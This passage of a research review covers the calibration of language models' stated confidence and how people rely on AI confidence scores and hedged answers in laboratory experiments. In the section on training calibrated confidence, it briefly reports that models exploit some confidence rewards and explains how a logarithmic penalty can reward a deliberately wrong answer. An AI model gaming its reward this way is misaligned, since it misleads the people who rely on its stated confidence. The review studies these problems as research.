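Michael and colleagues tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence in their answers and were right 79% of the time. The gap depended heavily on difficulty. In one task, the models guessed the age at which a person of a given sex and current age would die, then stated the chance that their guess was within a certain number of years. The researchers compared these stated chances with the true ones from official life tables. When the guess had to be within one year, the models stated 34.2% on average and the true chance was 9.6%. When it had to be within 20 years, they were underconfident, stating 80.5% when the true chance was 92.0%. People show the same pattern, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. It arises because confidence changes less than accuracy does as questions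 get harder.

The gap between stated confidence and accuracy was much larger in research mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra chose 100 open conjectures that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. On the 87 that were still open and clearly stated, its average estimate was 61.7%, but it settled only nine (10.3%). Letting the model choose probably widened the gap, because the list would tend to include problems it had overrated. Its estimates still helped to rank the problems. It settled 4 of the 17 it had rated at 75% or more, compared with 5 of the other 70. That ranking could help a mathematician decide what to try first, but the surgeon who needs to be 97.5% sure before skipping a biopsy needs the estimate itself to be accurate.

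In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Luis Sánchez (2026) compared AI models' stated confidence with their accuracy on questions about invented financial documents. When given only the relevant files, GPT-5.6-sol stated at least 90% confidence in all 123 of its answers. Its stated confidence averaged 98.5%, but it was right 82.9% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 was much better calibrated. When it stated 90% or more, its confidence averaged 94.5% and it was right 94.8% of the time, though its accuracy in that range fell to 88.9% when the folder also held irrelevant files. The test had only 41 questions, each asked three times. The automatic grader also rejected some correct answers because of their wording, so the true gaps may be smaller.

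Faulty marking also affected Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) noted that most models had calibration errors above 70% on it. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured errors between 40% and 73% for newer models, using a formula that differs somewhat from ECE. After faulty questions and answers were corrected, the range fell to 32–63%. On just the questions that had been corrected, GPT-5.2's error fell from 63% to 28%, which means much of its apparent overconfidence on them came from errors in the answer key.

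*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions, some of them practically unknowable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both had a Brier score of 0.103, where lower is better. A human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question scored 0.105. Claude Opus 4.6 was, if anything, underconfident. But five of the 15 models scored worse than they would have by guessing at random and stating 25% confidence each time. The worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newest models tested.

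Forecasts of football matches also look fairly well calibrated. *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) found no consistent bias in the probabilities that models gave for a win, draw or loss, although it averaged seven models' forecasts, which can hide individual models' errors. The result the models rated most likely happened 49.8% of the time in the least confident group of forecasts and 73.1% of the time in the most confident group.

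### How training changes confidence

A language model first learns to predict text, and at that stage its token probabilities are fairly well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. Companies then train it to follow instructions and give answers that human raters prefer, which tends to worsen calibration even as accuracy improves. OpenAI reported this for GPT-4, and *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) confirmed it in six newer models whose developers released versions from before and after this training. Average expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.06 to 0.22, while accuracy improved by about 5 percentage points.

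That comparison doesn't show how much of the miscalibration comes from training on preferences. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) provides better evidence by comparing different ways of training one small model on the same data. Training it to imitate correct answers produced well-calibrated confidence, while training it to favour chosen answers over rejected ones made calibration worse. On the multiple-choice tasks, the chosen answers were the correct ones, so a human preference for confident writing can't explain the result. That preference may still add to miscalibration in commercial models. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite work by Jixuan Leng and others showing that reward models, which score a model's answers during preference training, favour confident responses whether or not they are correct.

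Scoring rules also encourage bluffing. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), drawing on Kalai and colleagues, explains that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so guessing doesn't lower a model's score.

Models also seem to state more confidence in answers presented as their own. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues presented identical answers as either the model's own or the user's, the models' stated confidence was about 18 percentage points higher, on average, for answers presented as their own. Presenting a model's answer as the user's before asking for its confidence therefore improved calibration without retraining.

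The evidence on reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering, is mixed. On the age-at-death task, Michael and colleagues found that reasoning models were better calibrated than ordinary chat models, with an average ECE of 0.037 compared with 0.150. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) also found them better calibrated, although they rarely stated confidence below 55%. But *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) found that more reasoning raised models' confidence in their wrong answers on questions they got wrong at every level of effort. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash how confident climate experts were in various statements. The model overstated the experts' confidence by 6 points with no reasoning and by 21.3 points with a modest amount. Training models to reason seems to improve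 calibration overall, but having them reason for longer doesn't reliably improve it and can make it worse.

### Why a good average can mislead

An AI's confidence scores can match its accuracy on average but overstate it for some patients. Suppose an AI gives 1,000 lung spots a score of 0.98, and 980 of them turn out to be cancer. Of the 1,000 spots, 950 are of a familiar kind, and 941 of those are cancer. The other 50 are in patients with an unusual lung disease, and only 39 of those, or 78%, are cancer. With the payoffs used earlier, operating on the patients with the unusual disease immediately would produce an average net loss of 1 unit per patient, while doing a biopsy first would produce a gain of 6.8.

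Real results vary in a similar way. *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 2,000 medical exam questions across 20 specialties. The models' average ECEs ranged from 0.06 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 0.127 for GPT-4o. By specialty, ECE ranged from 0.041 for skin conditions to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were systematically overconfident. With only 100 questions per specialty, chance probably accounts for some of that difference. Still, a hospital that knew only a model's overall score could badly misjudge the model's calibration in a particular department.

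People often consider an irreversible step when a case is unusual and the standard options have failed. Such cases are likely to be harder for the AI too, and the hard-easy effect suggests that its overconfidence will be greatest on them. Because these cases are rare, the overconfidence is also hard to detect quickly. A hospital that follows up five of the unusual spots in a year has a 29% chance of finding that all five were cancer, which would seem to support the AI's stated confidence of 0.98.

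### Training models to state calibrated confidence

Developers can reward a model for honest confidence as well as for right answers. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to give an answer and a confidence q, with this reward:

reward = correct − (q − correct)²

The model's score is 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus a penalty equal to the squared difference between that number and its stated confidence. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, the average penalty is 0.24 when the model states 60% and 0.40 when it states 100%. The average penalty is lowest when the stated confidence equals p, the chance of being right. The average score is then p − p(1 − p), or p², so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

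Unlike the squared penalty, a logarithmic penalty can give a model a higher score for a deliberately wrong answer than for an honest attempt. A model with a 30% chance of being right would earn about −0.31 on average for an honest attempt, but could get 0 by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports that models exploit some confidence rewards on practical datasets.

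Damani and colleagues' method produced a very well-calibrated model on the kind of question used in training. The model's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.03, compared with 0.37 for a model rewarded only for right answers, and its accuracy was almost the same. On six other sets of questions, its ECE was 0.21, still much lower than the 0.46 of the model rewarded only for right answers and the 0.40 of the original model, but seven times as high as on the kind of question used in training.

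In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained a model with Damani's reward and moved it from an easier set of mathematics problems to a harder one. Its accuracy fell by 39.1%, but its average confidence fell by only 9.7%. Their explanation is that models rarely state low confidence before this training. The models they examined stated less than 50% confidence in fewer than 5% of their answers. A model learns from the answers it produces during training, so if it almost never states 30%, it gets little chance to learn when 30% would be right.

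The proposed remedy is to show the model examples across the whole range of confidence before reward training. In tests with five training methods, this extra step reduced ECE from 0.24–0.48 to 0.17–0.19 on general-knowledge and reasoning questions unlike the mathematics used in training. That is a large improvement, but an average error of 17 points is still far too big for a decision that depends on whether the true probability is 85% or 98%.

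## Laboratory experiments with numerical confidence scores

An overconfident score does harm only if someone relies on it. Most laboratory tests of this reliance follow a similar procedure. Participants answer a question, see an AI's answer with a confidence estimate, and decide whether to change their own answer. Most participants are students or members of the public, and they usually earn a small bonus for correct answers.

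### Following the more confident advice

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, ran an early experiment whose task others have since reused. They asked 72 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to use eight facts from a person's census record, such as age and occupation, to judge whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. After 20 practice cases, participants did 40 more in which they gave their own answer, then chose between it and the AI's. They earned 5 cents for each right answer and lost 2 cents for each wrong one. Half the participants saw the AI's confidence, shown as the number of times out of 10 it would be right about similar people. These scores were well calibrated.

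When the AI disagreed with them, people who saw no confidence score switched to its answer about equally often regardless of how confident it was. People who saw the scores switched much more often when the AI's confidence was above 80%. Between 50% and 80%, showing the score made little difference. High scores also made participants who couldn't see the AI's answer more willing to hand it the case.

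But the scores didn't make people's final answers significantly more accurate. Zhang and colleagues think this is because the cases that were hard for the AI were also hard for people. Participants alone were right 65% of the time and the AI 75%, and the AI was more accurate at every level of confidence. When the AI was very confident, people had usually reached the same answer already, so there were few mistakes to correct. When it was unsure, their own answers were no more accurate than the AI's.

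Confidence scores help most when the person has information the AI lacks, as an invented example shows. Suppose half the cases are easy and half are hard. The AI is right on 90% of the easy cases and 55% of the hard ones, while a person is right on 80% and 52%. Always following the AI gives the right answer in 72.5% of cases. Following it only on the easy cases, where its confidence is high, gives 71%. If the person could get 70% of the hard cases right, the same policy would give 80%.

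Zhang and colleagues tried to create that situation by hiding marital status, the most informative of the eight facts, from the AI in half the groups. This made no significant difference, perhaps because it lowered the AI's accuracy by only about one percentage point. Each combination of conditions also had only nine people, so the experiment could easily have missed a small benefit.

Later experiments have found modest benefits or none. In *Combining uncertainty information with AI recommendations supports calibration with domain knowledge* (2023), Vasudevanallur Subramanian, Canfield and colleagues asked 201 people to identify plants and animals in 32 photographs. Everyone saw the AI's suggested labels in order of likelihood, and about half also saw a probability for each label. Those who saw probabilities were right 57% of the time, compared with 52% for the others, but were not significantly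 more confident in their answers. The group that saw probabilities would still have done slightly better by always choosing the AI's first suggestion, which was right 59% of the time.

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found no significant benefit from showing people an AI's probabilities. They gave university students ten visual pattern puzzles or ten logic questions from the US law school admission test, with help from an AI that was right on six of the ten. On the logic questions, students who saw only the AI's answer scored 48.5%, and those who also saw its probabilities scored 47.0%. The AI for these questions was ChatGPT-5, which often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers. On the visual puzzles, where the probabilities were more spread out, students who saw them scored highest, at 60.5%. But with 20 students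 per group, their lead over the other groups with AI help could have been due to chance.

### When the stated confidence is wrong

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles and advice from a simulated AI that was right on ten of them. The AI described itself as highly, moderately or slightly confident, without giving a percentage. On eight puzzles its confidence matched the result: it was either highly confident and right or slightly confident and wrong. On seven its confidence was mismatched, meaning it was either highly confident and wrong or slightly confident and right. On the other five it was moderately confident. Seeing the advice raised people's accuracy by 20 percentage points on the matched puzzles and by 2 on the mismatched ones.

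Fregosi and colleagues also measured how often people who started with the right answer switched to the AI's wrong one. The ratio of switching to keeping the right answer was 0.14 when the AI was slightly confident and 0.46 when it was highly confident. People were therefore more likely to be misled by highly confident errors, but they still kept the right answer more often than not.

The AI's misplaced doubt had a larger effect. The equivalent measure for keeping a wrong answer despite correct AI advice was 0.54 when the AI's confidence matched the result and 6.29 when it didn't. People whose first answer was wrong usually ignored correct advice if the AI sounded unsure of it. If the advice is to stop and get a biopsy, misplaced doubt could lead to an irreversible mistake, just as misplaced confidence could.

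Better calibration would probably achieve less than the 20-point gain. A well-calibrated AI is still wrong on one in five of the answers it gives with 80% confidence, and Fregosi and colleagues would count each of those errors as miscalibrated. They compared puzzles on which the AI's confidence matched whether its answer was correct with puzzles on which it didn't. The two sets also contained different puzzles, which everyone saw in the same order, so some of the gap may come from difficulty or practice.

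Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, varied an AI's confidence scores while keeping its accuracy the same. They asked 126 people whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its stated confidence averaged 60% for one group, 70% for another and 80% for the third. In a second experiment, with another 126 people, the researchers added a warning before ten practice photographs, telling participants whether their AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident. Participants also learned whether each of their practice answers was right, and how accurate the AI had been overall.

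| AI's average stated confidence | Warning and feedback | How often people adopted its advice | Gain in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | No | 40% | 6.5 |
| 70% | No | 57% | 11.9 |
| 80% | No | 70% | 7.2 |
| 60% | Yes | 45% | 7.0 |
| 70% | Yes | 59% | 12.5 |
| 80% | Yes | 46% | 8.0 |

Without a warning, raising the average confidence score from 60% to 80% increased adoption by 29 percentage points, although the advice was no better. People gained most from the well-calibrated AI. In a separate test of the photographs, participants averaged 65% without help. If those working with the well-calibrated AI started near that level, they finished at about 77%, better than the AI alone. That would fit Zhang and colleagues' explanation, since someone who knows Chicago may recognise a street that the AI can't.

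Few people noticed that the scores were wrong. Only 26% of those with the overconfident AI described it as overconfident, and 29% of those with the underconfident AI described it as underconfident. But they had little chance to find out, because Li and colleagues asked them after just ten photographs and hadn't told them any of the right answers. Even with the answers, a person would need roughly 80 cases to tell with reasonable certainty whether an AI is right 70% or 80% of the time.

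The warning and feedback raised the share of people who recognised that the AI was overconfident to 74%, and people accepted fewer of its mistakes. But they also rejected more of its correct advice, so their final accuracy barely changed. Taking about 10 points off each score would have been sensible, but people also lost trust in the AI's answers and adopted them less often than people did with the equally accurate, well-calibrated AI.

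### How AI confidence affects people's confidence in themselves

Working with an AI may also change how sure people are of their own judgement. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, had 270 people do the income task in three rounds of 40 cases, first alone, then with an AI, then alone again. The AI was right 80% of the time, and its stated confidence averaged 80.4%. People gave their own answer and confidence before seeing the AI's.

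During the second round, people's average confidence in their own answers moved closer to 80.4%, narrowing the gap by 0.42 standard deviations. In the third round, after the AI had gone, the gap was still 0.30 standard deviations smaller than at the start. Some people who had been surer than the AI became less sure, and some who had been less sure became surer. The effect was similar whether the AI gave advice, shared the decision or made every decision while the person watched.

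Half the participants learned after each case whether they had been right, and this feedback weakened the effect. In the third round, their confidence was no longer significantly closer to the AI's than at the start. Among participants without feedback, the gap between their confidence and the AI's was still 0.41 standard deviations smaller than at the start.

The drift moved most people's confidence further from their actual accuracy. They were right only 64% of the time without the AI's help. In the second round, 201 of the 270 were overconfident but still less confident than the AI, so moving towards 80% made them more overconfident. More confident people were slightly more accurate in the first round, with a correlation of 0.17, but there was no significant correlation in the second or third.

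The experiment had no group that did all three rounds without an AI, so practice, or the tendency of extreme first scores to become less extreme later, could explain part of the drift. The lack of such a group also makes the difference that feedback made harder to interpret, because feedback would change people's confidence even without an AI.

The AI's influence was clearer once people had seen its advice. Among those who had the AI as an adviser, average confidence differed from the AI's by 7.9 percentage points for first answers and 3.0 points for final answers. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* found a smaller effect in the same direction. In that 2026 experiment, people rated their confidence in their decisions at about 5.9 out of 7 when the AI's certainty was high and 5.6 when it was low.

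AI advice can raise people's confidence in themselves even without a confidence score. Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, asked people to plan events such as a camping trip or an office recruitment day. In an experiment with 300 people, they gave a randomly chosen group a plan written by a language model, which made that group more confident in both the AI and their own planning. In an earlier experiment, 200 people could choose whether to see the AI's plan, from which the researchers had removed an important step. Those who asked for it wrote more detailed plans but tended to miss that step.

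People follow an AI less readily when they are confident in their own answer. In another experiment by Cohen and colleagues, 27 master's students solved visual puzzles, rated their confidence from 1 to 5, and then saw an AI's answer. When the AI disagreed with them, they adopted its answer 81.8% of the time if their confidence was 1 and 35.9% of the time if it was 5. After allowing for whether the student and the AI were right, each extra point of confidence was associated with about 42% lower odds of adoption. The analysis was exploratory and covered 206 disagreements. The students saw no confidence score from the AI and knew only that it had been right about 76% of the time in the past.

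Confidence only partly protected students from the AI's mistakes, since even the most confident students deferred to the AI in more than a third of disagreements. Students' confidence was also a poor reason to reject the AI's answer, because their first answers were right only 37% of the time, although their average confidence was 3.7 out of 5.

These findings suggest that AI confidence can have opposite effects over time. A high score makes people more willing to accept the AI's current answer. But if working with a confident AI also makes them more confident in their own judgment, they may later reject good advice. In the 2025 experiment by Li and colleagues, people whose self-confidence was less well calibrated rejected more of the AI's correct advice. They also accepted slightly less of its wrong advice, but their final answers were still less accurate.

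### Matching the AI's confidence to the person's

Even a perfectly calibrated score can be hard to use. Suppose an AI gives a 60% chance of drawing a red card from each of two packs. One pack is actually 75% red and the other 45% red, so 60% is right on average. A player sees a few cards from each pack and, by bad luck, they are mostly black from the first and mostly red from the second. The player is now more confident of drawing red from the second pack, even though red is less likely there, and the AI's score doesn't correct the mistake because it is the same for both packs.

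*Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2023) sets out the theory behind this problem. A sensible person becomes readier to bet on red when either their own confidence or the AI's goes up. That rule can work well only if red really is at least as likely when both are higher. Researchers call this property alignment, and measure departures from it as

alignment error = max [P(red | a, h) − P(red | a′, h′)], where a ≤ a′ and h ≤ h′

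Here a and a′ are levels of the AI's confidence in red, and h and h′ are levels of the person's. The error is the largest drop in the probability of red when neither confidence level falls. In the example, it is 30 percentage points.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, ran an experiment in which 703 people played an online card game. In each of 24 rounds, players saw 21 cards from a pack of 65, guessed the colour of a card drawn at random, and stated their confidence. They then saw the AI's probability of red and could change their guess. Each point was worth 12 pence. The AI was perfectly calibrated by design, but the researchers varied which cards the players saw. The largest alignment error was 0.20 in the worst-aligned group and 0.06 in the best.

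Among players whose first guess was the worse bet, those in the better-aligned groups were at least 15 percentage points more likely to end up with the better one. But these groups had also seen different selections of cards, which may have affected more than alignment. A fourth group allows a cleaner comparison because it saw the same kinds of packs and the same proportions of red cards as the worst-aligned group, but the researchers had adjusted its AI scores using data from earlier players. The adjustment reduced the largest alignment error to 0.12 and improved final choices by only about 2 percentage points.

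The gain may have been small because a lot of misalignment remained. People may also need practice to use aligned scores well. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026) shows mathematically that perfect alignment makes it possible to learn more efficiently when to rely on an AI. A hospital that checks only whether an AI's scores match its accuracy could miss misalignment, which also depends on how those scores combine with its doctors' own judgements.

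### From puzzles to irreversible choices

Most of these tasks can't show whether AI confidence lowers the decision threshold. When people must choose one of two answers and every mistake is equally bad, they should choose whichever is more likely to be right. The tasks have no option like leaving a lung spot alone, which has its own risks and benefits, and most gave people no way to pay for a further check. If someone switches to the AI's answer after seeing a high score, the simplest explanation is that they now think it more likely to be right. The experiments are therefore good evidence that confidence scores change beliefs.

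The scores were often too coarse or too low to test differences like the one between 85% and 98% in the surgical example. In the photograph experiment, scores stayed within 15 points of their average, so even the overconfident AI's scores never went above 95%. Zhang and colleagues rounded scores to the nearest tenth, so 96% and 99% both appeared as 10 out of 10.

People rarely notice miscalibration when they don't learn the right answers, and this finding probably does apply outside the laboratory. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) cites an experiment by Amy Rechkemmer and Ming Yin in which an AI's observed accuracy affected people's acceptance of its advice more than its stated confidence did. Someone making a rare and irreversible decision may have only the stated confidence to go on. For example, a commander who orders a strike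 on a vehicle may never find out for certain who was in it.

It is less clear how higher stakes would change people's willingness to act on a confident score. Li and colleagues expect fear of losses to make people more cautious in medicine and military work, but none of the experiments above varied the stakes. The closest evidence comes from a task in which one of the two possible answers was an accusation.

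In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025), 373 people acted as judges and decided whether written statements about events such as car accidents were true. A fictitious AI lie detector rated each statement from −50 (certainly a lie) to 50 (certainly true), and people answered on the same scale. The AI was 89% accurate for one group and 54% accurate for the other. People's ratings were on average 19 points closer to "true" than the AI's when it rated a statement as a lie, but only 5 points closer to "lie" when it rated one as true. For statements it rated as lies, the gap between its ratings and people's grew as its confidence increased.

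Some of that last result is arithmetic, because a person who ignores the AI and always answers 0 will be about 45 points away from a very confident verdict and 5 points away from a hesitant one. But this doesn't explain why people resisted accusations more than verdicts of "true". Loconte and colleagues suggest that people assume others are honest, and that accusing someone has negative social consequences. The first would affect what people believe, and the second would make them need more certainty before accusing someone. The experiment can't separate these explanations. Resisting the AI also made people less accurate. With the more accurate AI, their ratings distinguished true statements from lies with an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.90 for the AI alone.

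People may be less cautious when they have asked for the AI's opinion. Loconte and colleagues describe an earlier lie-detection experiment by Alicia von Schenk and others, in which people were reluctant to accuse anyone without AI support. Those who chose to see the AI's verdict were more likely to follow an accusation than those who were given no choice. People who were already suspicious may have been more likely to ask. But a doctor or commander who consults an AI before a drastic step may well be leaning towards that step already, too.

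## Laboratory experiments with hedged wording, explanations and polished presentation

Most people who ask a chatbot a question never see a confidence score, so they have to judge how far to trust the answer from its wording and any caveats, explanations or links. Researchers have varied these features one or two at a time, mostly in experiments that gave members of the public factual questions.

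### Hedged answers to medical questions

*I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the most direct tests of verbalized uncertainty. The researchers gave 404 people on Mechanical Turk eight yes-or-no medical questions that few lay people could answer from memory. Some participants worked without AI. The rest saw answers with links to sources, presented as the output of a fictional AI search engine. Microsoft's Copilot had produced these answers in July 2023, and the researchers chose four questions it had answered correctly and four it had got wrong.

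One group saw only plain answers that began with "Yes" or "No". Two other groups saw the same answers, but half began with a hedge. The hedges were first-person for one group, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems like", and impersonal for the other, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than a plain one.

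| | Agreed with the AI | Correct overall | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 58% | 74% | 78% | 65% |
| AI, no hedges | 81% | 64% | 89% | 33% |
| AI, first-person hedges | 75% | 73% | 90% | 48% |
| AI, impersonal hedges | 78% | 68% | 89% | 40% |

First-person hedges significantly reduced agreement with the AI and made people more accurate. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects in the same direction, but these could have been due to chance. The improvement came on questions the AI got wrong, although people who saw first-person hedges still did worse on those questions than people without AI.

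The AI also changed how people checked. They said they had used their own internet search for 93% of their answers without the AI, but only 19% with the unhedged AI. Some of that difference is reasonable, because the AI supplied links and people said they had relied on reading them for roughly two-thirds of questions. But they clicked on a link for only about a third of questions. One participant admitted assuming the AI was right whenever a link's title matched its answer.

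Hedges brought some of the checking back. People in the first-person group said they had searched the internet for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the unhedged ones, though they were no more likely to click on the links when an answer was hedged. Most people who saw hedges thought the AI had failed to find or understand the information, or had found conflicting sources. A few thought its makers were protecting themselves from blame, an interpretation that gives readers little reason to check the answer.

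### Lower trust or better discrimination?

Hedges can reduce overreliance by making people trust all of an AI's answers less, or by helping them tell its right answers from its wrong ones, an ability called discrimination. In a hypothetical example, an AI answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right, and people who reject its answer choose the opposite one.

| | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | People's correct final answers |
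|---|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 72 | 14 | 78 |
| Hedges that lower trust | 60 | 9 | 71 |
| Hedges that improve discrimination | 72 | 9 | 83 |

Either kind of hedge cuts the number of wrong answers people accept from 14 to 9, so the two would look equally good in a study that measured only overreliance. But the kind that lowers trust also makes people reject 12 more right answers, and people's overall accuracy falls. Sensitivity (d′ in signal detection theory) is about 0.8 in the first two rows and 1.4 in the third.

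Lower trust improves accuracy if the AI is wrong often enough. Suppose it gets only 50 of the 100 questions right, and people accept the same proportions of its right and wrong answers as before. Hedges that lower trust then raise the number of correct final answers from 60 to 65. With these acceptance rates, such hedges improve accuracy whenever the AI is right less than 62.5% of the time. The AI that Kim and colleagues used was right only half the time, so almost anything that made people doubt it was likely to improve accuracy.

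The results depend on the comparison. People in the first-person group accepted right answers about as often as people who saw no hedges, but accepted fewer wrong ones. They were therefore better at telling right answers from wrong ones, with a sensitivity of about 1.2 instead of 0.8. Within the first-person group, however, people accepted roughly 93% of unhedged right answers and 89% of hedged ones, and 56% of unhedged wrong answers and 48% of hedged ones. Sensitivity was about 1.3 for both hedged and unhedged answers. The impersonal hedges lowered acceptance of right answers from 95% to 83% and of wrong answers from 67% to 52%, and sensitivity fell from about 1.2 to 0.9.

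So a hedge made people warier of the answer it was attached to, whether or not that answer was wrong, which is unsurprising because the hedges were random and carried no information. The first-person group also did well on unhedged answers, getting 74% of those questions right, which is harder to explain. Seeing some hedges may have made people more careful in general, or this group may have happened to contain more careful people, as each group had only about 100 members. The split between right and wrong answers was exploratory, and the estimates are imprecise.

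An impersonal hedge lowered users' accuracy by about 12 percentage points when the AI was right and raised it by about 15 when the AI was wrong. These figures imply, as a rough estimate, that it would help only on answers with less than about a 57% chance of being right. For a first-person hedge, the threshold is around 70%. An AI that is usually right would therefore make its users less accurate by hedging everything. The form of the warning also matters. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), marking uncertainty word by word increased people's agreement with the AI.

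Accuracy is the wrong measure, though, when one kind of mistake is much worse than the other. Suppose the AI in the invented example recommends surgery for 100 patients, of whom 80 have cancer, and a surgeon who doubts the advice orders a biopsy. Using the values given earlier, lower trust leads to 17 extra biopsies, a loss of 17 units, but prevents five needless operations, avoiding a loss of 200. A general fall in trust is beneficial here, even though the surgeon is no better at spotting the AI's mistakes. But if there were no biopsy, and doubting the advice meant leaving an aggressive cancer untreated at a loss of 100 units per patient, the 12 extra rejections of good advice would lead to a loss of 1,200 units.

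### What readers can tell from a model's wording

Hedges should help readers tell right answers from wrong ones if they appear on the answers most likely to be wrong. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) examined how much of a model's uncertainty reaches the reader. Across their experiments, 301 people each saw 40 questions with answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 or GPT-4o, all now old models. Participants estimated the probability that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the models' token probabilities, which participants couldn't see.

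With the models' normal explanations, people were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC between 0.59 and 0.60 (0.5 is guessing). The models' token probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78, so they contained useful information about which answers to doubt, but the explanations conveyed very little of it.

People also overestimated how accurate the models were, perhaps partly because of the choice of questions. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many on which the models had low confidence, so the models were right only 50–63% of the time. Anyone used to a chatbot doing better would have started with estimates that were too high. The choice of questions doesn't explain why people were so poor at ranking the answers by how likely they were to be right.

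In a second set of experiments, the models wrote explanations that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Each came in a long version, a short version and a version with only the answer and the phrase. The phrases strongly affected people's confidence that the answer was right. People were also more confident in the long explanations, which were typically 64 to 115 words long, than in the short ones, and least confident when they saw only the answer and the phrase. The extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUROC was 0.54 with the long explanations and 0.57 with only the answer and the phrase.

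Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the phrase always matched the model's confidence. They kept only the existing ratings in which the phrase happened to fit, such as "I am not sure" on an answer with a low token probability. In this subset, people's estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Real users might respond more strongly, since people who kept seeing well-placed hedges could learn to take them seriously.

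Matching the phrases to the model's confidence did not improve people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer would have been right 39%. People could tell that an answer was doubtful, but they didn't know enough to find a better one.

This limit matters less for many irreversible decisions. A surgeon who learns that a diagnosis is doubtful can postpone the operation even without knowing what the spot is. Participants in the experiment could not postpone their decisions, so it could easily have missed the main benefit of honest hedging.

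### The same phrase from different systems

People interpret a phrase like "I'm pretty sure" partly by comparing it with what the same speaker usually says. *REL-A.I* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) tested this with a trivia game in which players saw a question and only the opening of an AI's reply, such as "I'm certain it's...". They could either rely on the hidden answer, which would gain or lose them points, or say they would look it up later, which scored nothing. Each of the three experiments had 50 players.

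In one experiment, players used two AI systems to answer the same 30 geography questions. One system mixed moderately confident phrases with very confident ones, and the other mixed the same moderate phrases with doubtful ones. Players relied on the moderate phrases about 5 percentage points more often when they came from the system that usually sounded doubtful. The difference was about 20% for the phrase "I'm pretty sure it's".

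Reliance also varied with the subject of the question. Players relied on moderately confident phrases 58.5% of the time in college mathematics and 49.6% of the time in law. They relied on phrases that expressed real doubt 14.6% of the time in mathematics and 7.3% in law. Zhou and colleagues suggest that people still think of computers as calculators. If so, a hedge may be a weaker warning when a system estimates a dose or the strength of a beam than when it interprets a contract.

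Friendly greetings such as "I'm happy to help!" made the system seem much warmer but raised reliance by less than 2 percentage points on average. Zhou and colleagues also report a 30% difference in reliance between people who found the greeting system more competent and those who found it less competent. This is a correlation, and some people may have rated the system as more competent because they were already inclined to rely on it.

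The game probably exaggerates the effect of wording, because the players had no other information to guide them. They also knew that their scores wouldn't affect their pay. But it does show that if a company attached "I'm pretty sure" to answers that are right 75% of the time in two different products, users of one product could still act on the phrase more often than users of the other.

Developers also have a commercial reason to avoid hedging. After the geography game, 74% of players said they would work with the confident system again, compared with 40% for the doubtful one. Kim and colleagues found a smaller effect. People who saw first-person hedges rated their willingness to use the search engine at an average of 2.9 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.3 for people who saw no hedges.

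### Plain statements and detail

An answer with no confidence wording may be the most persuasive. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) measured belief directly by asking 304 people to rate factual claims and controversial opinions before and after reading an AI response. Participants used a slider from 0 to 100 to show how likely a claim was to be true, or how far they agreed with an opinion.

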